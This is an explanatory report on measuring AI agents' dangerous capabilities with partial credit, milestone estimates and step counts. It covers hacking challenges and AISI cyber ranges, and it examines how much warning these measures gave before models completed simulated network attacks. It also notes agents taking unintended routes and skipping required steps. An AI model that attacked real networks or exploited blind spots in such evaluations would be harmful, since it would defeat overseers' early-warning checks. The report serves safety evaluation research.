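Xu and colleagues ran eight agents on 198 of their tasks. Manus had the highest success rate, 8.0%, but earned only 23% partial credit. Comet succeeded on 6.0% of tasks but earned 48% partial credit. The difference in success is too small to be sure of, given a standard deviation of about two points for each agent, but the difference in partial credit is large. Xu and colleagues suggest that Comet got the intermediate work right but failed to combine it in its final answer. Twelve graduate students, with an hour per task, earned 35% partial credit, less than Comet, but succeeded more often, at 10%. They usually failed by leaving out one requirement of a long task.

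The mix of tasks also weights the overall score. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 computer jobs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 0.69, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.67. It led because of 30 new jobs in which agents had to work out how a hidden program behaves and rebuild it. On those jobs, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.93 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.84. On the other 47, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead, by 0.57 to 0.54.

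### DeepRed and partial credit in security challenges

In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) used partial credit to measure hacking, a potentially dangerous skill. Their test, DeepRed, consists of ten capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice computer to find hidden text called the flag. In preliminary testing, no agent found the final flag in any challenge, so solve rates could not have ranked the models.

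Only challenges with published solution write-ups were chosen, and each write-up was turned into a sequence of yes-or-no checkpoints. The checkpoints describe results, such as gaining access to an account, and don't require a particular tool. An agent's score is the share of checkpoints it reaches.

Four people labelled 60 runs, with two people reading each run. At first, a single run could take several hours. Their labels agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), which suggested the checkpoints were clear enough to automate the work. One language model then summarised the log of each run, and another used the summary to mark the checkpoints. This took minutes, but its accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the summary.

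The ten models in the main test were all commercially available and cost no more than $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Each attempted every challenge three times, with up to 60 actions per run. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of checkpoints on average, and its reported range (29–44%) lies above every other model's. MiniMax-M1, Devstral 2512, MiMo-V2 Flash and Palmyra X5 averaged 20–22%, but their ranges overlap, so these scores do not reliably rank them. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed at 16%, then Nova-2 Lite (13%), Grok Code Fast 1 and Qwen3-Next 80B (both 12%), and Nemotron-3 Nano (5%).

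The scores also showed that the agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions. After that, many repeated failing commands or started again. They did better on challenges that followed a common pattern than on those that needed an unusual discovery. Average completion ranged from 24.6% on the easiest challenge to 10.1% on the hardest. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the agents knew the tools well enough but struggled to combine what they had found and to change a failing plan.

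These results don't cover the strongest models of 2026, which the price limit may have excluded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The DeepRed challenges are also fairly easy, and some models may have seen the write-ups in training.

### When checkpoint scores mislead

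Easy early steps can inflate a score. If the designer of the concert task split the five details into ten smaller ones, Agent X's share of steps would rise from 70% to 80% with no change in its work. A similar effect could occur in DeepRed, where many agents completed the opening stages but failed later. Li and colleagues reduce the problem in the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench by giving little weight to simple checks the agent can see and most of the credit to harder, hidden cases. Evaluators can also publish the success rate at each checkpoint, so readers can tell whether a score rose because of the easy ones.

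A capable agent may take a valid route that the designer did not expect. In the weather-station task, an agent that skipped the archive and looked up the hottest day in a published record would get the right answer but pass only one of the ten checkpoints. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route, though they noticed no alternative routes in the runs they read. *OSWorld 2.0* instead checks the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order.

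Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) propose another remedy in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*. When a run passes the official test, they mark every checklist item covered by that test as satisfied. This corrects the scores of successful runs, but an agent that is close to success by an unlisted route will still get a low score. That is a serious gap in a warning system, because a model might find a method that the experts missed.

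Checking only the final state also misses correct work that an agent later overwrites. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li and colleagues therefore graded each three-hour run every 30 minutes, which can show when this happens. The repeated grading also showed that 42% of successful runs reached the pass mark only after the first hour, and that a one-hour test would have ranked the model Hunyuan hy4 ninth instead of fourth.

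An agent can also earn checkpoints by luck. If the weather archive held files from two stations, an agent that chose one at random would be right half the time, and a lucky choice could let it reach several later checkpoints. Repeated runs show how often this happens. Graders can also require evidence. Xu and colleagues check answers against the web pages an agent cites, so an unsupported guess fails. Qin and colleagues count only tool outputs and file contents shown in the log, and ignore what the agent says it has done.

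Partial scores are perhaps most misleading when an agent does nearly everything except the decisive part. In one task used by Qin and colleagues, three failed runs met three, five and all nine of the nine requirements. The third failed because the official test rejected the file it had saved. Qin and colleagues add the official result as a tenth item, which lowers that run's score from 100% to 90%, and separately report whether a run violated any requirement. Across their data, the checklist score without the official result was only a modest guide to success. When one passing and one failing run were picked at random, the passing run had the higher score about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

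Averages over many checkpoints can also hide a difference in the ability to finish. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% partial credit and completed 13.0% of jobs. Claude Opus 4.8 earned only about a tenth more partial credit but completed more than one and a half times as many jobs. However, some failed runs fall far short of success. On nine of the 24 jobs that no model solved in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, no model scored above 0.2.

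### What makes a checkpoint useful

A checkpoint should be something a grader can observe, such as a file with the right contents. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining each stage by a condition the work must meet, not by the number of turns or tool calls. An agent can issue 50 commands without making progress, and one command can change hundreds of files.

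A checkpoint should also be necessary for the task, or at least clearly helpful. *OSWorld 2.0* had two people complete every task and then studied runs by several agents, partly to remove checkpoints that an agent could pass without doing what the user wanted. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route could earn credit. If some trial runs succeed, evaluators can test a checkpoint by checking whether runs that reach it complete the task more often than runs that don't.

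Evaluators should fix the checkpoints before the run. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, choose ones that match what a favoured model achieved. Qin and colleagues had a language model write each checklist from the task's instructions and official test, and froze it before anyone scored a run. Every item had to quote the instructions, and the model writing the checklist didn't see a reference solution, so that the list would not favour one way of doing the task.

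Checkpoints are harder to set in advance when nobody has done the task. DeepRed could rely on write-ups by people who had solved the challenges, but even those can leave out steps or describe only one of several routes. For an attack that nobody has carried out, experts would have to guess the stages.

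## Estimating the chance of full success from milestones

An agent's partial score doesn't give its chance of finishing a task, but evaluators can estimate that chance with the milestone method, multiplying the agent's success rates at stages that it starts with the earlier work already done. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2024 for tasks on which full successes are too rare to count. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the chance of solving a task with $n$ stages as

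$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i),$$

where $M_i$ means that the agent has completed stage $i$. The formula assumes that the agent can solve the task only by completing every stage in the set order.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to open an online shop for a hat maker, a task with four stages. Evaluators prepare a starting point for each stage, such as an empty rented server for the second, and let the agent try each stage 100 times.

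| Stage | Successes in 100 attempts | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a server | 20 | 20% |
| Install the shop software | 10 | 2% |
| Connect a payment service | 25 | 0.5% |
| Complete a test order | 20 | 0.1% |

The agent should therefore open the shop about once in a thousand full runs. If the evaluators had made 100 full runs instead, they would have had a 90% chance of seeing no success.

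The estimate of 0.1% is still rough, with a standard error slightly under half its value. But the evaluators would need about 4,700 full runs to get the same precision by counting successes. Those runs would include about 5,700 attempts at single stages, compared with 400 for the milestone method. Most of the runs would fail at renting the server, and only about 23 would reach the test order.

Højmark and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. If evaluators make as many attempts at each stage as they would have made full runs, the variance of the milestone estimate is never larger. Their proof comes down to the inequality

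$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\right) \le \frac{1}{p}-1,$$

where $p_i$ is the success rate at stage $i$ and $p$ is the product of all the rates. For the hat shop, the left side is 20 and the right side is 999. The proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds with the exact one.

The saving comes from the prepared starting points. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a test of agents that find their way between buildings, instead calculates stage rates from ordinary full runs. Multiplying these rates only reproduces the overall success rate. If 200 of 1,000 runs pass the first stage, 20 the second, five the third and one the fourth, the product is exactly one in 1,000. If no run reaches the fourth stage, its success rate is undefined, and evaluators learn nothing about how hard that stage is.

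### Kinship with rare-event simulation

Engineers use a similar method, called subset simulation, to estimate the chance that a system will fail when failures are very rare. The underlying idea of multilevel splitting goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 on how particles pass through matter. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply it to small language models. Each sample gets a score $s$, and the rare event happens when the score reaches a high level $L_K$. With lower levels in between, starting from $L_0 = -\infty$,

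$$P(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

The algorithm starts with many samples and discards those below the first level. It then copies the remaining samples, varies the copies slightly and repeats the process at the next level. Parulekar and Liu used this to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token highest, even when this happened as rarely as one time in a billion.

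An agent's run usually has no such score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that either deletes important data or doesn't. The ideal score for an unfinished run would be the chance that the event will still happen, but at the start of the run, that chance is what the evaluators are trying to find out. Milestones are a hand-designed substitute, and their quality depends on how well the designer understands the task.

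The milestone method also produces starting points more crudely than subset simulation, which varies its samples to represent the whole range of states that reach a level. Evaluators using the milestone method start from either a solution written by a person or a randomly chosen successful attempt by the agent at the previous stage.

### Estimates checked against full runs

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with two to eight stages each. They chose tasks in which each stage depends on the result of the previous one, which should favour the method. GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted four of the tasks and GPT-4o the other six. The researchers ran every task in full 100 times and every stage 100 times, starting the later stages from the agent's own successful attempts.

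They then graded the full runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value at every stage, in order. Under the looser rule, only the final answer had to be right. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Success rate with stages enforced | Success rate on the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 95.2% | 96% | 96% |
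| Analyse a table of food sales | 76.9% | 73% | 95% |
| Calculate a volume of freon | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

With the stages enforced, nine of the ten success rates fell within the method's 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten fell outside it, and all ten estimates were too low.

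Two of the seven misses were by less than two percentage points. A success rate measured in 100 runs is uncertain by about four points, so those two could be due to chance. The gaps on the freon and folder tasks are far too large to be due to chance.

The estimates were too low because agents found other ways to reach the answer. In about a third of the runs on the freon and folder tasks, the agent gave the right final answer without submitting every intermediate value correctly and in order. The milestone method counts only successes that pass through the listed stages. The designer of the hat shop task might have overlooked that an agent can open a shop on an existing marketplace, which needs no server, software or separate payment service. If the agent succeeded this way in 1% of its runs, its true success rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the milestone estimate.

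Such routes are probably more common in realistic work than in these ten tasks. Højmark and colleagues give the example of repairing a large program, where an agent could start with any of several faults. Overlooking these routes would lead evaluators to underestimate the agent, which is a worse error than overestimating it when the task is dangerous.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with newer models. They gave 19 models chains of up to 20 jobs that involve requests to web services, and also tested each job separately. On chains of 20 jobs, the models' success rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their success rates on the separate jobs. Few of the jobs depended on one another, and successful runs on most of these chains made a median of only 14 requests. The models had probably skipped jobs that the final result didn't require,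 so the product included unnecessary jobs.

Neither study provides much evidence about the rare successes the method was designed to estimate. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, nine of the ten tasks had a success rate of at least 20% even under the strict rule, so evaluators could have just counted successes. In the tenth task, modifying a program twice, the estimate was 0.1% and the measured rate was 1%, but that was one success in 100 runs, which is too little data to tell whether the estimate was wrong. A proper check on tasks this hard would take thousands of full runs, which the method is meant to avoid.

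### Prepared and reached starting points

Multiplying the rates requires the prepared starting points to resemble the states that agents reach by themselves, but it doesn't require the stages to be independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows how multiplication can give the wrong answer, using two steps that depend on the same coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a 50% success rate and the product is 25%, but the agent completes both half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 25%, but the agent never completes both.

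Starting the second step from the agent's own successful attempts at the first would solve this, as long as the saved state includes whatever links the two steps. An agent that has passed the first step has already had heads, while a solution written by a person doesn't show how the coin landed. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) makes the same point about guarantees, since a limit on average error across separate problems may not hold for the states that earlier stages produce.

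Testing an agent from a clean starting point can make it look better than it is, because by the third stage of a real run it may have a long history of failed commands and half-finished files. Sinha and colleagues read through failed agent runs and estimated how often earlier mistakes seemed to lead to more mistakes. Their estimates were roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on a test of simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that these estimates are subjective. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a more controlled comparison of repeated runs, in which an agent that had departed from the usual sequence of tool calls was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it again at the next call.

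Clean starting points may push the estimate up while alternative routes push it down, and evaluators can't assume that the two errors cancel. They could test a stage from both a clean starting point and the agent's own earlier work, then report both rates, though the second test is possible only if the agent sometimes passes the earlier stages.

### Expert best-of-N

If an agent never completes a stage, the milestone estimate is zero. For this case Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N, which measures how much help the agent needs. Each time the agent has to act, the model writes $N$ possible continuations, and the evaluators sort them from most to least probable. A human expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number $i$, the estimate is multiplied by

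$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}.$$

The first continuation contributes a factor of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. These factors sum to 1 over all values of $i$, so they can serve as a prior probability for each choice. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more information they have supplied.

The estimate can be far too low because even an easy step halves it. If the expert picks the first continuation ten times in a row, the estimate is $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, even though the agent may have needed no help. If 90% of the continuations at every step were useful, the agent's chance of getting through all ten steps would be about 35%.

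Højmark and colleagues show that no formula can reliably convert a task's score into its success rate. Someone could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", until its score matched that of a hard task, even though their success rates would be very different.

In the experiments, the estimates had little relation to the true success rates and were always too low. On the task of repeatedly doubling a number, the estimate was 0.4%, but the agent succeeded 96% of the time. On the freon task, the estimate was 0.2% and the true rate was 91%. The researchers left out attempts that failed even with the expert's help. Counting those as zero would have lowered the estimates further.

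They see the method as a flawed form of importance sampling, in which a researcher samples from a distribution $q$ that makes the event common and weights each sample $x$ by $p(x)/q(x)$, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under $q$. At a step where almost every continuation helps, the weight should be close to 1, but expert best-of-N never gives a weight above 1/2.

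Yang and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it produces the rare event more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration by multiplying each result by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. For events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in their most easily checked tests, even counting the work of altering the model. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it on two models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Small differences between the two models at each token also multiply over a long output, which can make the estimate unstable and is a serious obstacle for agents that work for hours.

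Expert best-of-N doesn't need a list of stages, and it can bring out behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary runs. But a person has to read many continuations at every step, and the result is better treated as a description of the help the model received than as a probability.

### What a clean sheet certifies

Evaluators often find that an agent fails every attempt at every stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls this a clean sheet and examines how much it shows about an agent that can keep trying. For a single task, the upper bound on the chance of success over repeated attempts depends only on the number of attempts, but with several stages it also depends on what happens after a failure.

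Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of four stages and makes 20 attempts, each at a single stage. If every failure sends it back to the first stage, it must pass four times in a row to finish. Those four passes could start at any of the first 17 attempts, and the chance of four passes from any given start is $0.01^4$, or one in 100 million. The agent's chance of finishing is therefore at most 17 in 100 million.

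If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes anywhere among the 20 attempts. The chance of that is

$$\sum_{j=4}^{20}\binom{20}{j}\,0.01^{\,j}\;0.99^{\,20-j} \approx 0.000043,$$

or about 4 in 100,000. That is some 250 times as high, with the same agent and the same stage rates. If the agent can save its progress only once, after the second stage, the chance lies in between, at about 1.5 in a million.

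Real tasks differ in whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. An agent that has rented a server for the hat shop still has it if the installation fails, but an intruder whom a company detects and locks out may have to start again.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a result from Phuong and colleagues. Two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at every stage of a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues gave an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single full run would succeed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that if every failure erases all progress, an agent could make 185 attempts before the risk of success might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit falls to 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

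Forty failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time if the success rate at each stage were 8.8%, because $(1-0.088)^{40}$ is about 0.025. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is about 0.00006. Such a run could start at 166 different positions before the total chance reached 1%, which corresponds to 169 attempts. A computer search over every combination of stage rates consistent with the failures raised the figure to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance of at least four successes is below 1% for 10 attempts and above 1% for 11.

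Ten attempts at a four-stage task is little more than two per stage, and a patient agent would make many more. Doubling the test to 20 failures per stage raises the limit to at least 2,427 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only to 19 if the agent keeps its progress. To show that the risk of full success stays below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures in total with a full reset and 16 million without one. A small test with no successes can therefore be reassuring when failure erases the agent's progress, but is very weak evidence otherwise.

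### Assumptions that the tests leave unchecked

These limits also depend on assumptions that stage-by-stage tests can't check. Whatever has happened earlier in a real attempt, the agent's chance of success at each stage must never exceed its chance from the prepared starting point. This could fail if the agent arrives with something the evaluators didn't provide, such as notes on how the server works. Averaging over many attempts doesn't rule out the problem. Suppose an agent begins 1% of its campaigns with a plan that gets it through every stage, and otherwise always fails. Tests from fresh starts would show a 1% success rate at each of the four stages. Multiplying those rates would give a one in 100 million chance of finishing, when the real chance is one in 100.

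The calculation also assumes that no other route exists and that the agent can't skip a stage. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, agents found other routes even in tasks chosen for their fixed order, which gives good reason to doubt this assumption. For example, the hat shop's milestone results would not show whether an agent could open a shop on a marketplace instead.

Finally, the estimate assumes that the agent does not learn between attempts. In a test, each attempt starts from the same prepared state, but in a real campaign the agent may remember its failures. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time on its first try might succeed 30% of the time after one informative failure, and the test would still record 1%. Evaluators could check for this by letting the agent retry a stage several times in one session, with its memory intact, and seeing whether its success rate rises.

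## How much warning step counts gave in simulated cyber attacks

Evaluators can find out how much warning a score gave only after a model has succeeded at the task. That hasn't happened for most dangerous tasks, but it has for some simulated cyber attacks. AISI has step counts for two of them, going back to a model released in August 2024, and models finished both in the spring of 2026.

### What warning time depends on

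Warning time is the time between a signal from a continuous measure and the first end-to-end success. Suppose the average number of steps completed rises by $v$ a month. Evaluators raise the alarm when it reaches $a$, and the first complete run comes when it has reached $s$. The warning time is then

$$W = \frac{s-a}{v} - d,$$

where $d$ is the delay before a test shows that the score has passed $a$.

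A testing schedule that works when progress is slow may give no warning once progress speeds up. Suppose the alarm is set at 10 steps, the first complete run comes when the average reaches 22, and tests are six months apart. If the average rises by half a step a month, it takes 24 months to climb from 10 to 22, and evaluators lose at most six of those months waiting for the next test. If it rises by two steps a month, the climb takes only six months, and evaluators could lose all six.

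Variation between an agent's runs makes this worse, because a small test can put the average a step or two too low. If that keeps the average just under the alarm level, the evaluators get no warning until the next test. They could set the level lower, but then the alarm may go off years before any model can succeed, and a developer who has paid for safeguards too early may ignore the next one. Nobody knows $s$ in advance either.

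All this would be easier with a measure on which equal gains represented equal progress. METR proposed one in 2024. It sorted tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level four times as long as the one before. METR added up a model's average success rate at each level to get a total $L$, then converted that into $4^L/60$ hours. It wanted developers to be able to forecast this number and use it to state their safety buffers. METR admitted that it had not tested whether equal gains on the scale did represent equal progress, and that human working time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a model. It also suggested, very cautiously, that a model scoring under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, but frontier models passed one hour long ago.

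### The record on two ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or agents practise attacks. AISI's longer range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company network and has 32 steps. Its shorter range, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial control system and has seven. The early figures below come from an AISI paper comparing seven models, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The later figures come from two AISI blog posts, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Dates up to February 2026 are model release dates, and later dates are those of AISI's reports.

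| Date | Steps in range | Model | Token budget | Average steps | Best run | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | 32 | GPT-4o | 10M | 1.7 | – | 0 |
| Feb 2026 | 32 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10M | 9.8 | – | 0 |
| Feb 2026 | 32 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100M | 16 | – | 0 of 10 |
| Feb 2026 | 32 | Best of seven models | Up to 100M | – | 22 | 0 |
| Feb 2026 | 7 | Most recent models | Up to 100M | 1.2–1.4 | 3 | 0 |
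| Apr 2026 | 32 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100M | 22 | 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Apr 2026 | 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100M | – | – | 0 |
| May 2026 | 32 | GPT-5.5 | 100M | – | 32 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | 32 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 100M | – | 32 | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | 7 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 100M | – | 7 | 3 of 10 |

On the long range, the average at 10 million tokens rose by 8.1 steps in 18 months, or about 0.45 steps a month. If it rose evenly, it passed five steps around March 2025, so an alarm at that level would have given about a year's warning, provided somebody was running the test at the time. The paper includes a model from February 2026, so it came out no earlier than that month, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Outside readers had two months at most to act on the full trend, though AISI staff may have seen parts of it sooner.

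A forecaster who had only the trend from runs with 10 million tokens would have expected the first complete run much too late. At that trend's pace of 0.45 steps a month, the average would have taken 13 months to rise from 16 to 22, but it took about two. The comparison is a little unfair because the two averages come from runs with 100 million tokens, where newer models gain more.

Pass-fail scores on easier tasks seem to have given about as much warning as step counts. AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges, which test one skill at a time. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, a year before the first complete run on the long cyber range. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of these expert-level challenges.

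### What equal steps would predict

How surprising was the first complete run, given the averages? In a simple model, every step succeeds with the same probability $q$ and a run ends at its first failure. The average number of steps completed is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{32} q^i = \frac{q\,(1-q^{32})}{1-q},$$

and the chance of completing the range is $q^{32}$, the same formula as for a perfect answer of 32 tokens. For each average there is one value of $q$ that fits.

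| Average steps | Success rate per step | Predicted complete runs | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 (Opus 4.6, 10M tokens) | 91.2% | 5% | 0 |
| 16 (Opus 4.6, 100M tokens) | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| 22 (Mythos Preview, 100M tokens) | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Models completed the range less often than they would if every step were equally hard, but the counts are too small to prove much by themselves. With a true success rate of 22%, all ten runs would fail about 9% of the time. With a true rate of 46%, three or fewer would succeed about a quarter of the time.

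There is better evidence that the steps are unequal. The best run in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but by the paper's estimate those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. That is about 16 minutes for each step the run completed and about 48 minutes for each of the ten it didn't. (AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.) Also, if the steps were equally hard, a third of runs from a model that averages 16 steps should get past step 22. If none of Opus 4.6's ten runs did, the probability of that happening by chance with equally hard steps would be less than 2%.

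In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a similar result from a later test of GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, and then stalled. Its first eleven steps did not distinguish it from Opus 4.6, which went on to average 16 steps.

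A single hard step can make the average number of completed steps a poor guide to the chance of finishing. Suppose step 23 succeeds only 5% of the time and the other 31 steps each succeed 97% of the time. The average is again 16, but only 2% of runs finish. If the next model learns step 23 as well as the others, the average rises by a quarter, to 20, while the completion rate rises nearly 20-fold, to 38%.

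Differences in step difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because an agent can retry a failed step until its tokens run out. If all runs progress at a similar speed, they'll stop at roughly the same step, so they could average 16 steps with no complete runs even if every step were equally hard. More tokens would let those runs finish, but might not help with a step the model can't do. AISI warns that its charts don't make clear whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

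The equal-step model also implies a standard error of about 3.6 steps for a ten-run average of 16, as much as the AI models gained in eight months at the earlier pace. If the real runs varied less than that model implies, the standard error was smaller, but ten runs are still few for an alarm that depends on a difference of two or three steps.

### A steady climb and a late jump

Step counts on the short range gave far less warning. In February 2026 the most recent models averaged about 1.3 of its seven steps, and the best run of any model completed three. By May a model had completed all seven in three of ten attempts. If the steps were equally hard, an average of 1.3 would mean a 57% success rate per step and a 2% chance of finishing, so the February scores gave little reason to expect a complete run that spring.

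The one signal was that these models were the first to complete any steps reliably, as *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* notes. An alarm set at a single step would therefore have gone off in February, giving about three months' warning. But a threshold that low is hard to justify in advance. On the long range, GPT-4o would have set off the alarm twenty months before the first complete run.

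With only seven steps, the short range also measures progress coarsely. Each step is 14% of the total, compared with 3% on the long range, so a model can improve a good deal within a step without changing its score. An obstacle early in the chain also hides whatever the model could do later. When Mythos Preview failed to finish the short range in April, it got stuck on sections that involve ordinary computer systems. AISI therefore cautioned that the result didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. If evaluators had also started some runs beyond that point, as in the milestone method, they might have learned whether the model could complete the later steps.

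The completion came from a newer version of a model AISI had already tested, rather than from a new release. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) dates the change to a month after the model's launch. On the long range, the rise from three to six complete runs in ten could easily be luck, but on the short range the newer version did something no model had done before. Evaluators who test a model only when it is announced would miss a change like this, because they would not test again until the next announcement.

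### How the token budget moves the curve

Changing a model's token budget can shift its place on the trend by months. On the long range, the average number of steps completed rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, with no sign of levelling off by 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased Opus 4.6's average from 9.8 steps to 16. At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, new models would have taken about 14 months to make the same gain at the earlier pace. The person running the agent can get this gain without special skill by raising the token budget.

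AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the long range with fewer than 30 million tokens. A laboratory that capped its runs at 10 million would have recorded no complete runs for Mythos Preview, and might have concluded that the first success had not yet happened. The cap would have saved little money, since a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85 by AISI's figures.

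A token cap affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task with the time the task takes a person. The tokens needed grew roughly in line with human time, or a little more slowly. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. So an agent that fails a long task under a cap may simply have run out of tokens. If an agent's score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound, as with Mythos Preview, which was still gaining steps at 100 million tokens.

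Token budgets also affect how fast progress appears, and so how much warning a forecaster expects. AISI estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, like METR's but at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. These figures all assume a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. With a cap of 50 million, the trend for models of the past year was about 60% steeper, and the horizon of the strongest models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

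Suppose a developer sets its alarm at a horizon of two hours and expects danger at 16 hours, three doublings later. At 8 months per doubling, it has two years of warning. At 4.7 months, it has 14 months, or about nine if the steeper slope applies to that rate as well. The warning is shorter partly because progress sped up and partly because the two-year estimate was too long to begin with, since the smaller budget made progress look slower than it was.

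The 2.5-million-token cap is useful because without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to find the point where more tokens stop helping. That should give better warnings, but more tokens don't help on every kind of task. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as in programming and cyber attacks.

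### A test that models solved on first use

In April 2026, AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, and it began building harder ones. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed.

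Each model either succeeded in every completed run or failed every one. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until next year.

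Step counts gave no warning for Zero Energy, because models solved the range the first time AISI used it. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that frontier models could complete would have more than doubled while AISI was building the range. To get warning from a new test, evaluators therefore have to make it much harder than what models can do when they start building it.

Step counts would also be harder to define on this range. The Last Ones has a planned chain of steps, but AISI did not plant a way into Zero Energy, and the models found paths it had not intended. This makes the test more realistic, but it removes the fixed list of steps that the earlier scores relied on. Evaluators could still give credit for intermediate results that most routes would share, such as reaching a particular part of the network.

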